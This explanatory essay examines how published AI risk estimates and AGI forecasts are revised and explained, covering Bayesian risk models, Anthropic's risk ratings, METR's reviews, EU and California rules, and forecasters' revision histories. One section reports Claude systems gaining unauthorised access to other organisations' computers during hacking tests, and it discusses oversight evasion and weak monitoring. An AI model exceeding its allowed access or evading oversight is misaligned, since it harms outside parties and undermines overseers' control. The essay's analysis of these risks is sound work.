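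The modellers have the better argument about attribution as long as the model includes the important causes. If it doesn't, it will divide a revision precisely among the wrong causes. Asking experts for both a direct estimate and a modelled one would help, because if only the direct estimate rises, something outside the model has probably changed their minds.

### Networks for risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge when AI has pushed a risk past a tolerable level. The final node might have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", each with a probability. Other nodes would describe AI capabilities, attackers' behaviour and defences. Supporters could argue that the network's visible structure helps with attribution, since a user can trace an estimate back to its causes.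 A user could also set the final node to "intolerable" and see which causes become more likely, just as the positive tests made a leak more likely.

The proposal lets modellers use data to revise the numbers in the network. They treat an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of some defence at 20%, with a weight of 10 observations, or 2 successes in 10. The defence then succeeds in 16 of 40 real observations. The revised rate is (2 + 16)/(10 + 40), or 36%. If the expert's estimate had a weight of 160 observations, the same data would raise the rate only to 24%. If the publisher states the weight in advance, readers can calculate how much of the change came from the data.

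So far the proposal has only an illustrative network, about deceptive emails, and does not estimate the real risk. Jackson and colleagues found that there was no standard way to turn the results of AI evaluations into probabilities, the step that SaferAI leaves to experts. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes more continuous updating. Its users would state their initial beliefs about the safety of an AI system's data, hardware and model, then revise them as they observed the system interacting with its environment. If they logged their observations, they could trace each revision to the behaviour that prompted it.

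None of these projects appears to have published a second estimate of the same risk after new evidence came in. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argued that modellers should keep updating their models with evaluations, incidents and adversarial testing results. SaferAI already has evidence it could use. Its 2025 estimates relied on AI systems that solved 55% of the tasks in the Cybench benchmark and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than the earlier trend on another set of cyber tests and solved nearly all of its longest tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If SaferAI ran newer systems on its own two benchmarks, it could update its estimates without consulting the experts again, and the whole revision would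 come from the new scores.

This would work only until an AI system solved the hardest task the experts had considered. After that, no improvement in AI could raise the estimate. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that AI was taking only months to master tests meant to be challenging for years. Once the hardest task was solved, SaferAI would need a harder benchmark and new answers from experts, and changing both could move the estimate. SaferAI could measure that effect by running the same AI system through the old and new versions.

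### Tables, correlations and feedback

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a 2026 workshop where 22 experts discussed the problems of modelling AI risk. Its authors include people who worked on SaferAI's models and on the threshold proposal, so many of its criticisms apply to their own work.

One problem is the size of the tables. A node with two yes-or-no causes needs four rows, but a node with ten such causes needs 1,024. If each cause has four possible states, five causes are enough to require that many rows. Experts can't think carefully about that many cases, and a publisher who revised such a table would have trouble explaining each change.

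SaferAI keeps its tables small with logical rules. Under its "OR" rule, for example, an event happens if at least one of its possible causes brings it about, so the modeller needs only one number per cause. But this rule would give the wrong answers in the example of the two tests. If the capability and the leak each had a 90% chance of producing a positive, the rule would put the chance of a positive at 99% when both were present, instead of 90%. It would also put the chance at 0% when neither was present, instead of 10%, because SaferAI's version leaves out causes that the modeller hasn't listed. Once the evaluator had ruled out a leak, a single positive would then prove that the system had the capability.

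Another difficulty is that any two parameters might be correlated, and there are 10 pairs among five parameters and 45 among ten. Most current models treat their parameters as independent. The workshop report calls this rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. SaferAI partly allows for this by asking experts to estimate the chance of success at each step, given success at the previous one and the same benchmark result. But its model doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to attract more people.

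A missing link of this kind can make one cause look like two. Suppose better AI doubles an attack's chance of success, and this attracts 50% more attackers. Total risk triples, but the model shows it only doubling. If the modellers notice the extra attackers a year later and raise that number by half, readers will see a second revision that seems to have a separate cause. Adding the link in advance would avoid this, but someone would have to estimate how strongly attackers respond. According to the workshop report, uncertainty about such extra parameters can defeat the purpose of adding them.

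Feedback is even harder to represent, because the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. In reality, more attacks lead to better defences, which then change the attacks. A modeller can represent this by copying each node for every month or quarter, so that attacks in March affect defences in April, but this adds many more parameters. The AI Futures Project's model handles feedback in a similar way, by simulating AI research over time.

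Most current risk models describe a single period. When defenders adapt, somebody has to change the numbers by hand and explain to readers what prompted the change.

### Numbers from experts and simulated experts

Most of the numbers in these models come from judgement, so changing who supplies them can change the result. SaferAI compared human and simulated experts in its small-company scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. The increases in total damage could differ more than tenfold. If SaferAI replaced the simulated experts with people in its other eight scenarios, the estimates might rise greatly without any new evidence about AI.

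Some answers would also make the model respond strangely to evidence. For one factor, one human expert gave the same value for every benchmark task, so a better score could not change that part of the estimate. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task than for an easier one, even though SaferAI had told them that the AI system could solve both. A better benchmark score could then lower the estimated risk, and a calculation of each finding's contribution would accurately show this decrease as the effect of the score.

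Murray and colleagues tested their review process by falsifying three of twelve probabilities, along with the supporting reasons, before sending them to a security expert. The reviewer objected to all three. This is mild evidence that the review can catch gross errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

The workshop participants hoped that experiments could test parts of a model, since there are no past AI catastrophes against which to test the whole model. One such experiment is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the study's result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. The difference is the surprise, as in the New York Fed's nowcast, and publishing it would show readers how far the experiment had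 contradicted the experts. The participants generally thought that important new evidence should prompt an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule was not enough.

### When the structure changes

Nodes and arrows are difficult to change once modellers have built a network around them. But Jackson and colleagues recognise in both papers that a network can become out of date even if its owners keep adding data. New kinds of attack may need new nodes, and a finding has no effect on the estimate if the network has no node for it. SaferAI, for instance, assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI system's capabilities. Better safeguards would therefore leave its estimates unchanged until the modellers added a factor for them.

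Participants at the workshop increasingly favoured keeping several models with different structures. One way to combine them is Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that made better predictions. Suppose the evaluator of the two tests begins with equal confidence in the network that allows for a leak and in the one that treats the tests as independent. After two positives, the networks give estimates of 49% and 69%, which average 59%. But the first network assigned a probability of 33% to two positives, and the second assigned 23%. The first therefore gets a weight of about 59%, and the combined estimate is 57%. A publisher who uses this method should report the weights, because a shift in them can move the estimate even if the individual models don't change.

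A publisher who replaces one structure with another can run the old findings through both. Suppose the evaluator first publishes 69%, treating the tests as independent, then adds the leak to the network, searches for one and publishes 95%. With the old findings, the new structure gives 49%, so the change in structure lowered the estimate by 20 points and the search then raised it by 46. Readers who saw only the two published figures might credit the whole 26-point rise to the search.

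## Risk levels in AI developers' reports

In the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company rated four kinds of catastrophic risk in words.

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| AI sabotages the work or decisions of an organisation that uses it | "Very low but not negligible" |
| AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or leads to other catastrophic harm | "Very low" |
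| Individuals or small groups use AI to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Better-resourced groups use AI to create new kinds | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Just below these ratings, Anthropic wrote that risks were low for all four. So "low" sometimes means the level above "very low" and sometimes includes it. Anthropic gave no probabilities for these words in its summary. It was most concerned about sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by at least half (from 2% to 3%, for example), but that figure describes how much harm sabotage could do, not how likely sabotage is.

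For each risk, Anthropic assesses how much its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar systems and practices. The added risk could fall just because a competitor released something more dangerous.

### When a word changes

Suppose a developer uses "very low" for a risk between 0.01% and 0.1%, and "low" for one between 0.1% and 1%. If its rating goes from "very low" to "low", the risk could have barely changed or grown almost a hundredfold. If the developer hasn't stated the ranges, readers can't tell even that much about the size of the change.

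It is harder still to divide the change among its causes. Suppose two independent findings each triple the risk.

| Starting risk | After either finding alone | After both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (very low) | 0.03% (very low) | 0.09% (very low) |
| 0.02% (very low) | 0.06% (very low) | 0.18% (low) |
| 0.05% (very low) | 0.15% (low) | 0.45% (low) |

The evidence is equally strong in every row. But a developer that starts at 0.01% keeps its old rating, one that starts at 0.02% changes it only after both findings, and one that starts at 0.05% would change it after either. Whether a finding changes the rating therefore depends mostly on how close the old estimate was to a boundary. Readers can use the stated ranges to limit how large the revision could be, but they also need the developer's estimates within those ranges to divide it between the findings.

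A developer may reasonably think that publishing a figure like 0.05% would suggest more precision than its estimate has. It could still write that a finding had roughly tripled its risk estimate, which would tell readers the size of the effect without committing the developer to a probability.

### Anthropic's ratings from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic first rated the danger of AI acting against its developers' intentions in a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It has since included the same danger in its regular risk reports and in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers a single AI system.

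| Date | Main AI systems covered | Name of the risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Alignment risk | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Low" |

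The first two ratings are practically the same, although they cover different AI systems, so readers can't tell whether the risk stayed constant or rose within the range of "very low". In April Anthropic removed that doubt by adding that the risk was higher than before. It also disclosed its own errors. It didn't think they posed significant safety risks with a system of that ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable systems.

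Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it changed its rating from "very low" to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This explanation leaves out how much the incidents contributed, and they probably don't account for the whole rise since February. Anthropic already thought in April that the risk had risen, more than three months before it disclosed the incidents. Between February and August, it also moved on to newer AI systems, renamed the risk, and replaced an argument based on four main claims with one based on eight. An outsider can't tell whether the rating would have stayed at "very low" without the incidents.

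Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the systems to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and found a fourth in August. The fourth took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Anthropic did not yet know about it when it rated the risk "very low" in February. Whether or not the discovery affected the August rating, it was a reason to think that the February rating had been too low, not that AI had become more dangerous since.

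Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. If it had expected to find some, this should lower its risk estimate slightly, but readers would see the effect only if it were large enough to change the word used for the risk level.

Anthropic handled another old mistake more clearly. Its AI systems have filters, called classifiers, meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how these filters failed to cover the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. After discovering the gap, Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known kinds of weapon from "very low" to "low". Correcting the old rating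 let readers separate the effect of the mistake from the effects of anything that had happened since February.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", and only the summary sentence described all four risks as "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mistakenly describes this risk as staying at "low", and says Anthropic was less confident in the August rating because AI had outgrown its best tests. If August's "low" means the level above "very low", this risk rose too. The contents page of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a new threshold for the automation of AI research, so more than the wording of the rating changed.

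### OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI also uses words, but its levels now describe what an AI system can do, whereas Anthropic's ratings take safeguards into account. A system could therefore have "high" capability on OpenAI's scale and pose a "low" risk on Anthropic's.

In 2024 OpenAI rated new systems as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion. In April 2025 it rewrote the policy behind these ratings, the Preparedness Framework, dropping persuasion and the two lower levels and keeping "High" and "Critical". Every "medium" rating therefore disappeared because the scale had changed. That July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. The rating came partly from a decision to be cautious.

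### METR's review of October 2026

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the AI systems had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to alignment training, which is meant to give AI the goals its developers intend. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

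Two people who agree on a risk estimate should revise it differently if they have different reasons for it. Suppose two analysts estimate the risk of a catastrophe by multiplying three probabilities. The first mostly trusts the developer's training and safeguards, and the second mostly trusts that the AI isn't capable enough to do catastrophic harm.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
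| Chance that the AI has dangerous goals | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that safeguards then fail | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that the AI is then capable enough to cause a catastrophe | 50% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk if the AI is certainly capable enough | 0.2% | 10% |
| Risk if safeguards are certain to fail | 0.5% | 0.2% |

If a new system is clearly capable enough, the first analyst's estimate doubles and the second's rises a hundredfold. If an incident shows that the safeguards are useless, the first analyst's estimate rises fivefold and the second's doubles. Someone who knew only that both analysts rated the risk "low" could not have predicted either difference.

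METR's position resembles the second analyst's, so its agreement about the AI systems of July 2026 is little evidence about later ones. Anthropic had a newer system, Claude Mythos 5.1, by the start of September. But METR's position differs from Anthropic's only in degree, because Anthropic's argument also relies on limited capabilities. The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its AI systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight unnoticed.

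METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on limited capabilities in agreeing with Anthropic's first rating. In a review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed with "very low", although it found some of the supporting claims weak. It was confident partly because people had used the system for several weeks without a major incident. The January incident happened in a test, not in ordinary use, so it doesn't directly contradict this. But it shows that months can pass before a developer notices something serious, which makes a few weeks without a major incident less reassuring.

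In October METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement is limited evidence that the risk was low. Suppose a reviewer would endorse a "low" rating 90% of the time if the risk were low, and 60% of the time if it were higher. The endorsement would have a Bayes factor of 1.5, so a reader who was 50% confident in the rating should become only 60% confident.

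### Withheld evidence and outside reviewers

Developers remove some evidence from the public versions of their reports. Anthropic (2025) said it redacted its trial report because some details would help people misuse AI and others were commercially sensitive, with too little public benefit to justify releasing them. METR saw the removed text, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

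A reviewer who can see the hidden evidence can check that it doesn't undermine the published conclusion. In October, the hidden evidence partly did undermine it. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its AI was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful public reader would have trusted the monitoring too much. Jurkovic and colleagues, who did METR's review, saw only what Anthropic had written in the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but they reported that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change before publication.

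METR had much broader access for its November study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the study heavily, saying it wanted to avoid releasing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since faster competitors might increase the risks under review. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't choose among them without seeing the evidence. When METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, the companies withheld much less that mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from marked exceptions, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

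Careful wording can also hide a number. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If the next figure is 2.03, the public could read that AI has passed a factor of 2 and look for a cause, although the figure would have risen only 3% from 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July systems was low, but says Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

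Anthropic has an interest in low ratings. In February it used its conclusion that risks were low to argue that developing and releasing its AI was worthwhile for society. A higher rating would weaken that argument and might require expensive safeguards or delay a product. Even an honest company could be slower to accept evidence for a higher rating than for a lower one.

Critics doubt that METR can correct for this. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that its personal ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

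METR's record is some evidence that these ties haven't made it uncritical. When it reviewed Anthropic's February rating for automated research, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support "very low". It explained that the rating depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, so one changed answer would have shifted the result by about six percentage points. METR (2026) published two versions of that review in May, with an appendix on the differences between them, so readers can trace how its assessment changed. In the second version, METR anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

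For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR can vouch for its own reasoning about what it saw, but not for evidence that Anthropic didn't collect or share.

### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

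The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires a framework describing how the developer manages severe risks, and a report on each AI system with the developer's risk assessment and justification for accepting the risk. When developers update either document, they must include a change log explaining how and why it changed, with a version number and date.

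The change log for a system's report should therefore cover a revised risk estimate. But developers don't have to state how much each cause contributed, and they may express the estimate in words. The requirement applies to updates of an existing report, so if a developer rates one system "very low" and its successor "low", the successor gets a new report and no change log has to connect the two ratings. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

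California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems, requires large developers to publish a framework too. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They don't have to do the same for risk estimates. When they release a new system, they must summarise their assessment of its catastrophic risks, but they don't have to compare it with the previous assessment or explain any difference. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might stop developers from inventing an explanation but not from leaving it out.

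The law's estimates may measure a different quantity from those in a company's own risk report. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. In its February report, Anthropic used "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as threats to human existence, and left the legal definition to separate documents. A developer could therefore revise one estimate without changing the other, and neither SB 53 nor the EU Code would require it to explain the difference to the public.

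## How often published revisions are explained

Few rules require publishers to explain their revisions publicly, so explanations depend on each publisher's habits. Nobody appears to have counted how often publishers give reasons when they revise AI forecasts or risk estimates.

The closest evidence concerns first forecasts rather than revisions. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would progress in 2025, and only a few dozen gave reasons. Thirty-three explained their forecast of AI companies' revenue, but 22 of those explanations were too vague to show which measure of revenue the forecaster meant. Some people said they had extrapolated earlier trends, without saying which ones.

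### Nine revisions by five publishers

A small, preliminary count of well-known cases covers organisations that have published the same kind of estimate at least twice, whether of when advanced AI will arrive, how much it will change society or how dangerous it is. One of these estimates is the median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the main question about AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus.

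A revision counts if it came out by September 2026 and changed the estimated number or risk level. The grade depends only on what the organisation wrote when it published the new estimate. "Unexplained" means the organisation gave no cause for the change.

| Publisher | Revision | Change | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2022 survey | Human-level AI: 2061 to 2059 | Unexplained |
| AI Impacts | 2023 survey | Human-level AI: 2059 to 2047 | Unexplained |
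| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Model's date for automated coding: five years later | Sized |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder: about a year and a half earlier | Named |
| Lifland and colleagues (AI Futures Project) | August 2026 | Automated Coder: slightly earlier | Named |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP Wave 8, spring 2026 | Experts' average impact level: 7.86 to 8.06 | Unexplained |
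| Metaculus | October 2025 to September 2026 | AGI: June 2033 to February 2033 | Unexplained |
| Anthropic | Correction to February 2026 rating | Known biological and chemical weapons: "very low" to "low" | Sized |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Misalignment: "very low" to "low" | Named |

Four of the nine revisions are unexplained, three are named, two are sized and none is reproducible.

All four unexplained revisions combine many people's answers, while all five explained ones come from small teams or a company. A team that changes its mind usually knows some of the reasons, but a survey organiser has to ask respondents for theirs. The organiser may still describe the change in detail. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, but its announcement left the reasons to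 a separate analysis.

The AI Futures Project came closest to a reproducible explanation, because its models are public. In December 2025 it gave a size for each group of changes but not the order in which it had made them. In April it listed its main new parameters but mentioned minor changes without giving their values, including one to allow for the passage of time. The August update showed the effect of one change separately. The model had ignored the time companies need to retrain their AI systems with new methods, and Lifland and colleagues charted how correcting this slowed progress after the Automated Coder. They published nothing similar for the date of the Automated Coder itself.

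Anthropic's correction counts as sized only because it had a single cause, the gap in its bioweapon filters, which must account for the whole change. Anthropic's rating for automated research may also have risen in August, but the wording is too ambiguous to count the increase.

The table omits two well-known publishers, the International AI Safety Report and Epoch AI. The Safety Report, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises other people's evidence and gives no arrival date or probability of catastrophe of its own, so there are no such estimates to compare between editions. Its updates may still cause other people to revise their estimates. Epoch AI mainly measures trends and studies other people's forecasts.

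Nine revisions are too few to show how common explanations are. Even if they were a random sample, five explained revisions would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%. The sample isn't random, because publishers who revise their estimates publicly are easier to find than those who quietly stop mentioning an old number. Three of the five explained revisions also came from one team. The count does show that reproducible explanations are rare enough to be absent even among publishers who take revisions seriously.

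### Metaculus's detour

The Metaculus revision in the table is only four months, but the median for the same question has moved much further. An older copy of Metaculus's page, from when 1,499 people had forecast, shows a median of 4 April 2030. By about the end of October 2025, the median was June 2033. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog put it at February 2033 on 4 September 2026, and in early December Metaculus showed 15 April 2030. The median had moved more than three years later, then returned to within two weeks of its old value.

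Metaculus does not explain the revision. The page lists "key factors" suggested by users, but many are events that might happen, such as a war over Taiwan or strict regulation in the United States. Such an event can explain a revision only if forecasters changed their minds about how likely it was. One listed event, the AI Futures Project's announcement in November that it expected automated research in 2027, had happened by then and may have influenced some forecasters. The list does not show how much any factor changed the forecast.

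New members are another possible cause, since about 400 people joined between the first and last of these readings. Metaculus could check this by reporting the median for the same people at each reading. Without that, nobody can tell whether the people who once said 2030 changed their minds twice or others outnumbered them for a while.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts since 2018

Individual forecasters don't have this problem, but they can forget. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI. The table lists every change of a year or more between consecutive entries, which leaves out small differences that may come from rounding.

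| Forecaster | Date of change | Median | Reason in the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2020 | 2070 to 2050 | None |
| | November 2020 | 2050 to 2030 | None |
| | August 2021 | 2030 to 2029 | None |
| | December 2022 | 2029 to 2027 | None |
| | February 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Jurkovic |
| | August 2025 | 2028 to end of 2029 | Broad agreement with an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt |
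| Lifland | July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | Unexpectedly fast progress on two benchmarks |
| | January 2024 | 2050 to 2038 | Forgotten; probably fast progress, such as GPT-4 |
| | Mid-2024 | 2038 to 2035 | Forgotten; partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| | December 2024 | 2035 to 2032 | Early results from a timelines model, and high scores on a test of AI research |
| | April 2025 | 2032 to 2031 | Results from two versions of that model |
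| | July 2025 | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| | November 2025 | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from the new model |

Seven of the 13 changes have a stated reason and four have none. For the other two, Lifland wrote that he had forgotten why he updated and offered a guess. The history records that Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 when he joined OpenAI, but not what he learned there.

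The largest changes are the worst explained. The 13 changes total about 78 years, counting moves in both directions. The seven explained changes account for about 20 of those years, the two whose reasons were forgotten for 15, and Kokotajlo's four unexplained changes for 43.

Most of those 43 years may not reflect an equally large change of mind. In 2018 Kokotajlo had put a 30% chance on machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised this to 40%. From that ten-point rise, the authors inferred that his median had moved twenty years, from roughly 2070 to roughly 2050. The entry for November 2020 uses a different quantity. Kokotajlo had written that there was a 50% chance of reaching "the point of no return" by 2030, which could come before or after AGI. The apparent twenty-year move during 2020 is therefore partly a change of definition, but nobody can say how much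 of it is.

Only one of the seven changes before December 2024 has a clear reason, compared with all six since. By then the forecasters had begun building explicit models, which gave them something definite to cite. They also compiled the history in early 2026, when the later changes were easier to remember. The one early exception supports the second explanation, because Lifland's reason for July 2022 is a quotation from something he wrote at the time, so he did not have to rely on memory.

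Even in the better entries, forecasters name the evidence for a revision but not how much each piece contributed. In December 2024, for example, Lifland cited both a model and a benchmark for a three-year change without saying how many years each accounted for.

### Redwood Research's update of spring 2026

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explained a revision much more fully. In it, one researcher raised a personal estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%, or perhaps 26%. Going from 15% to 26% implies a combined Bayes factor of 2.

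The post named four main causes:

- Several new AI systems beat the author's expectations. One surprise would have mattered little, because some systems will always be better than expected, but the next releases then beat the raised expectations.
- AI completed software projects that would take people months or years, as long as it could cheaply check its own work.
- The author now expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026, with large returns.
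- Better "scaffolding", the software that organises an AI system's work on a long task, seemed to offer larger gains than the author had thought.

The post also explained how this evidence led to the forecast, which most announcements leave out. It argued that AI's success on projects it can easily check brought full automation much closer, even though such projects make up only a modest part of AI research. This was partly because the success was itself a surprise, and partly because AI had improved on these tasks at an accelerating rate that might later appear elsewhere.

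Some evidence pointed the other way, because AI still had poor judgement in many areas and its judgement was improving more slowly than its other abilities. The author also admitted a specific mistake. They had expected AI's 50% time horizon on the easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long. Because both figures are given, readers can see what surprised the author.

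More capable AI speeds up AI research, but the old forecast already allowed for this, and the author usefully warned against counting it again. The author also noted that the new probabilities were for a slightly easier milestone than in earlier posts, and that this alone would make them higher.

The post names four causes but does not divide the 11 points among them. Dividing them would have been hard because the causes overlapped, with the new AI systems doing part of the work on the large software projects. The author also described the numbers as unstable, and further thought alone had moved them toward later dates in the previous week. A rough estimate would still have helped, such as the probability without the large software projects.

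The same organisation had announced a change in the opposite direction the year before. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said that AGI before 2029 seemed "substantially less likely", because progress that year had been only a little faster than the historical rate. Reversing direction within a year can be the right response to a slow period followed by a fast one, though it may look like indecision.

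### Movement and uncertainty

Even without knowing the reasons for a forecaster's changes, a reader can partly test whether the forecaster revises their estimates too much. A rational forecaster's expected change is zero, so increases and decreases should roughly balance over a long record.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a second test from the same principle. They define two quantities for a forecast with probability *p*:

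movement = the sum of (new *p* − old *p*)² over all revisions

uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)

A forecast's uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. On average, the amount a rational forecaster's estimates move equals the fall in uncertainty, so large revisions should come with a matching gain in certainty.

Suppose someone forecasts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. The forecast starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of ¼ × ¾, or 3/16.

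| Tosses | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty the tosses removed. A single sequence can move more or less than this, so the test requires many forecasts.

Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of 291 geopolitical events that 3,408 people made between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% too much. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half, which suggests a personal habit rather than bad luck. Forecasts move too much when people overreact to news or give too little weight to what they already believed, and too little when people underreact.

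In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters may do the same. Those who follow every new AI system see plenty of weak evidence. If they overreact to it and underreact to the occasional strong finding, the two errors could partly cancel, and the total movement in their estimates could look normal.

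Most published AI forecasts don't suit the test. Redwood Research's revision from 15% to 26% has a movement of 0.012 and increased uncertainty from 0.13 to 0.19. Any move toward 50% increases uncertainty, so one such increase doesn't prove that the revision was unjustified. An answer on the AI Futures Project's blog made a similar point about the project's own model. It said that uncertainty about the Automated Coder date should fall on average as data come in, but could easily rise, especially if the date moves later.

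The test also needs far more revisions than anyone has published. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when the total movement is at least 3. A change of ten percentage points adds 0.01, so reaching 3 would take 300 such changes. Ten forecasters who each moved by ten points every quarter would need seven and a half years to make that many.

A series of dates is even harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however volatile, could be quite likely for a rational person, unless the observer also knows how uncertain the person was. A forecaster whose average date jumps between 2030 and 2045 may be overreacting or may have started out very uncertain. Median dates are no easier to judge. To make the test possible, a forecaster has to report the probability of the same milestone by the same deadline each time.

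### Forecasters who moved together

The test for predictable direction seems easier to apply, because it needs only the direction of each revision. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the medians of 15 forecasters, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus community, from about 2023 to April 2026. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved to earlier dates. During 2025, only one moved earlier and several moved later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved earlier.

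This looks suspicious because ten forecasters moving independently, each equally likely to go either way, would all go the same way only about once in 500 times. The chart's author also said that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict their next change, and admitted to having a feeling about which way the next one would go.

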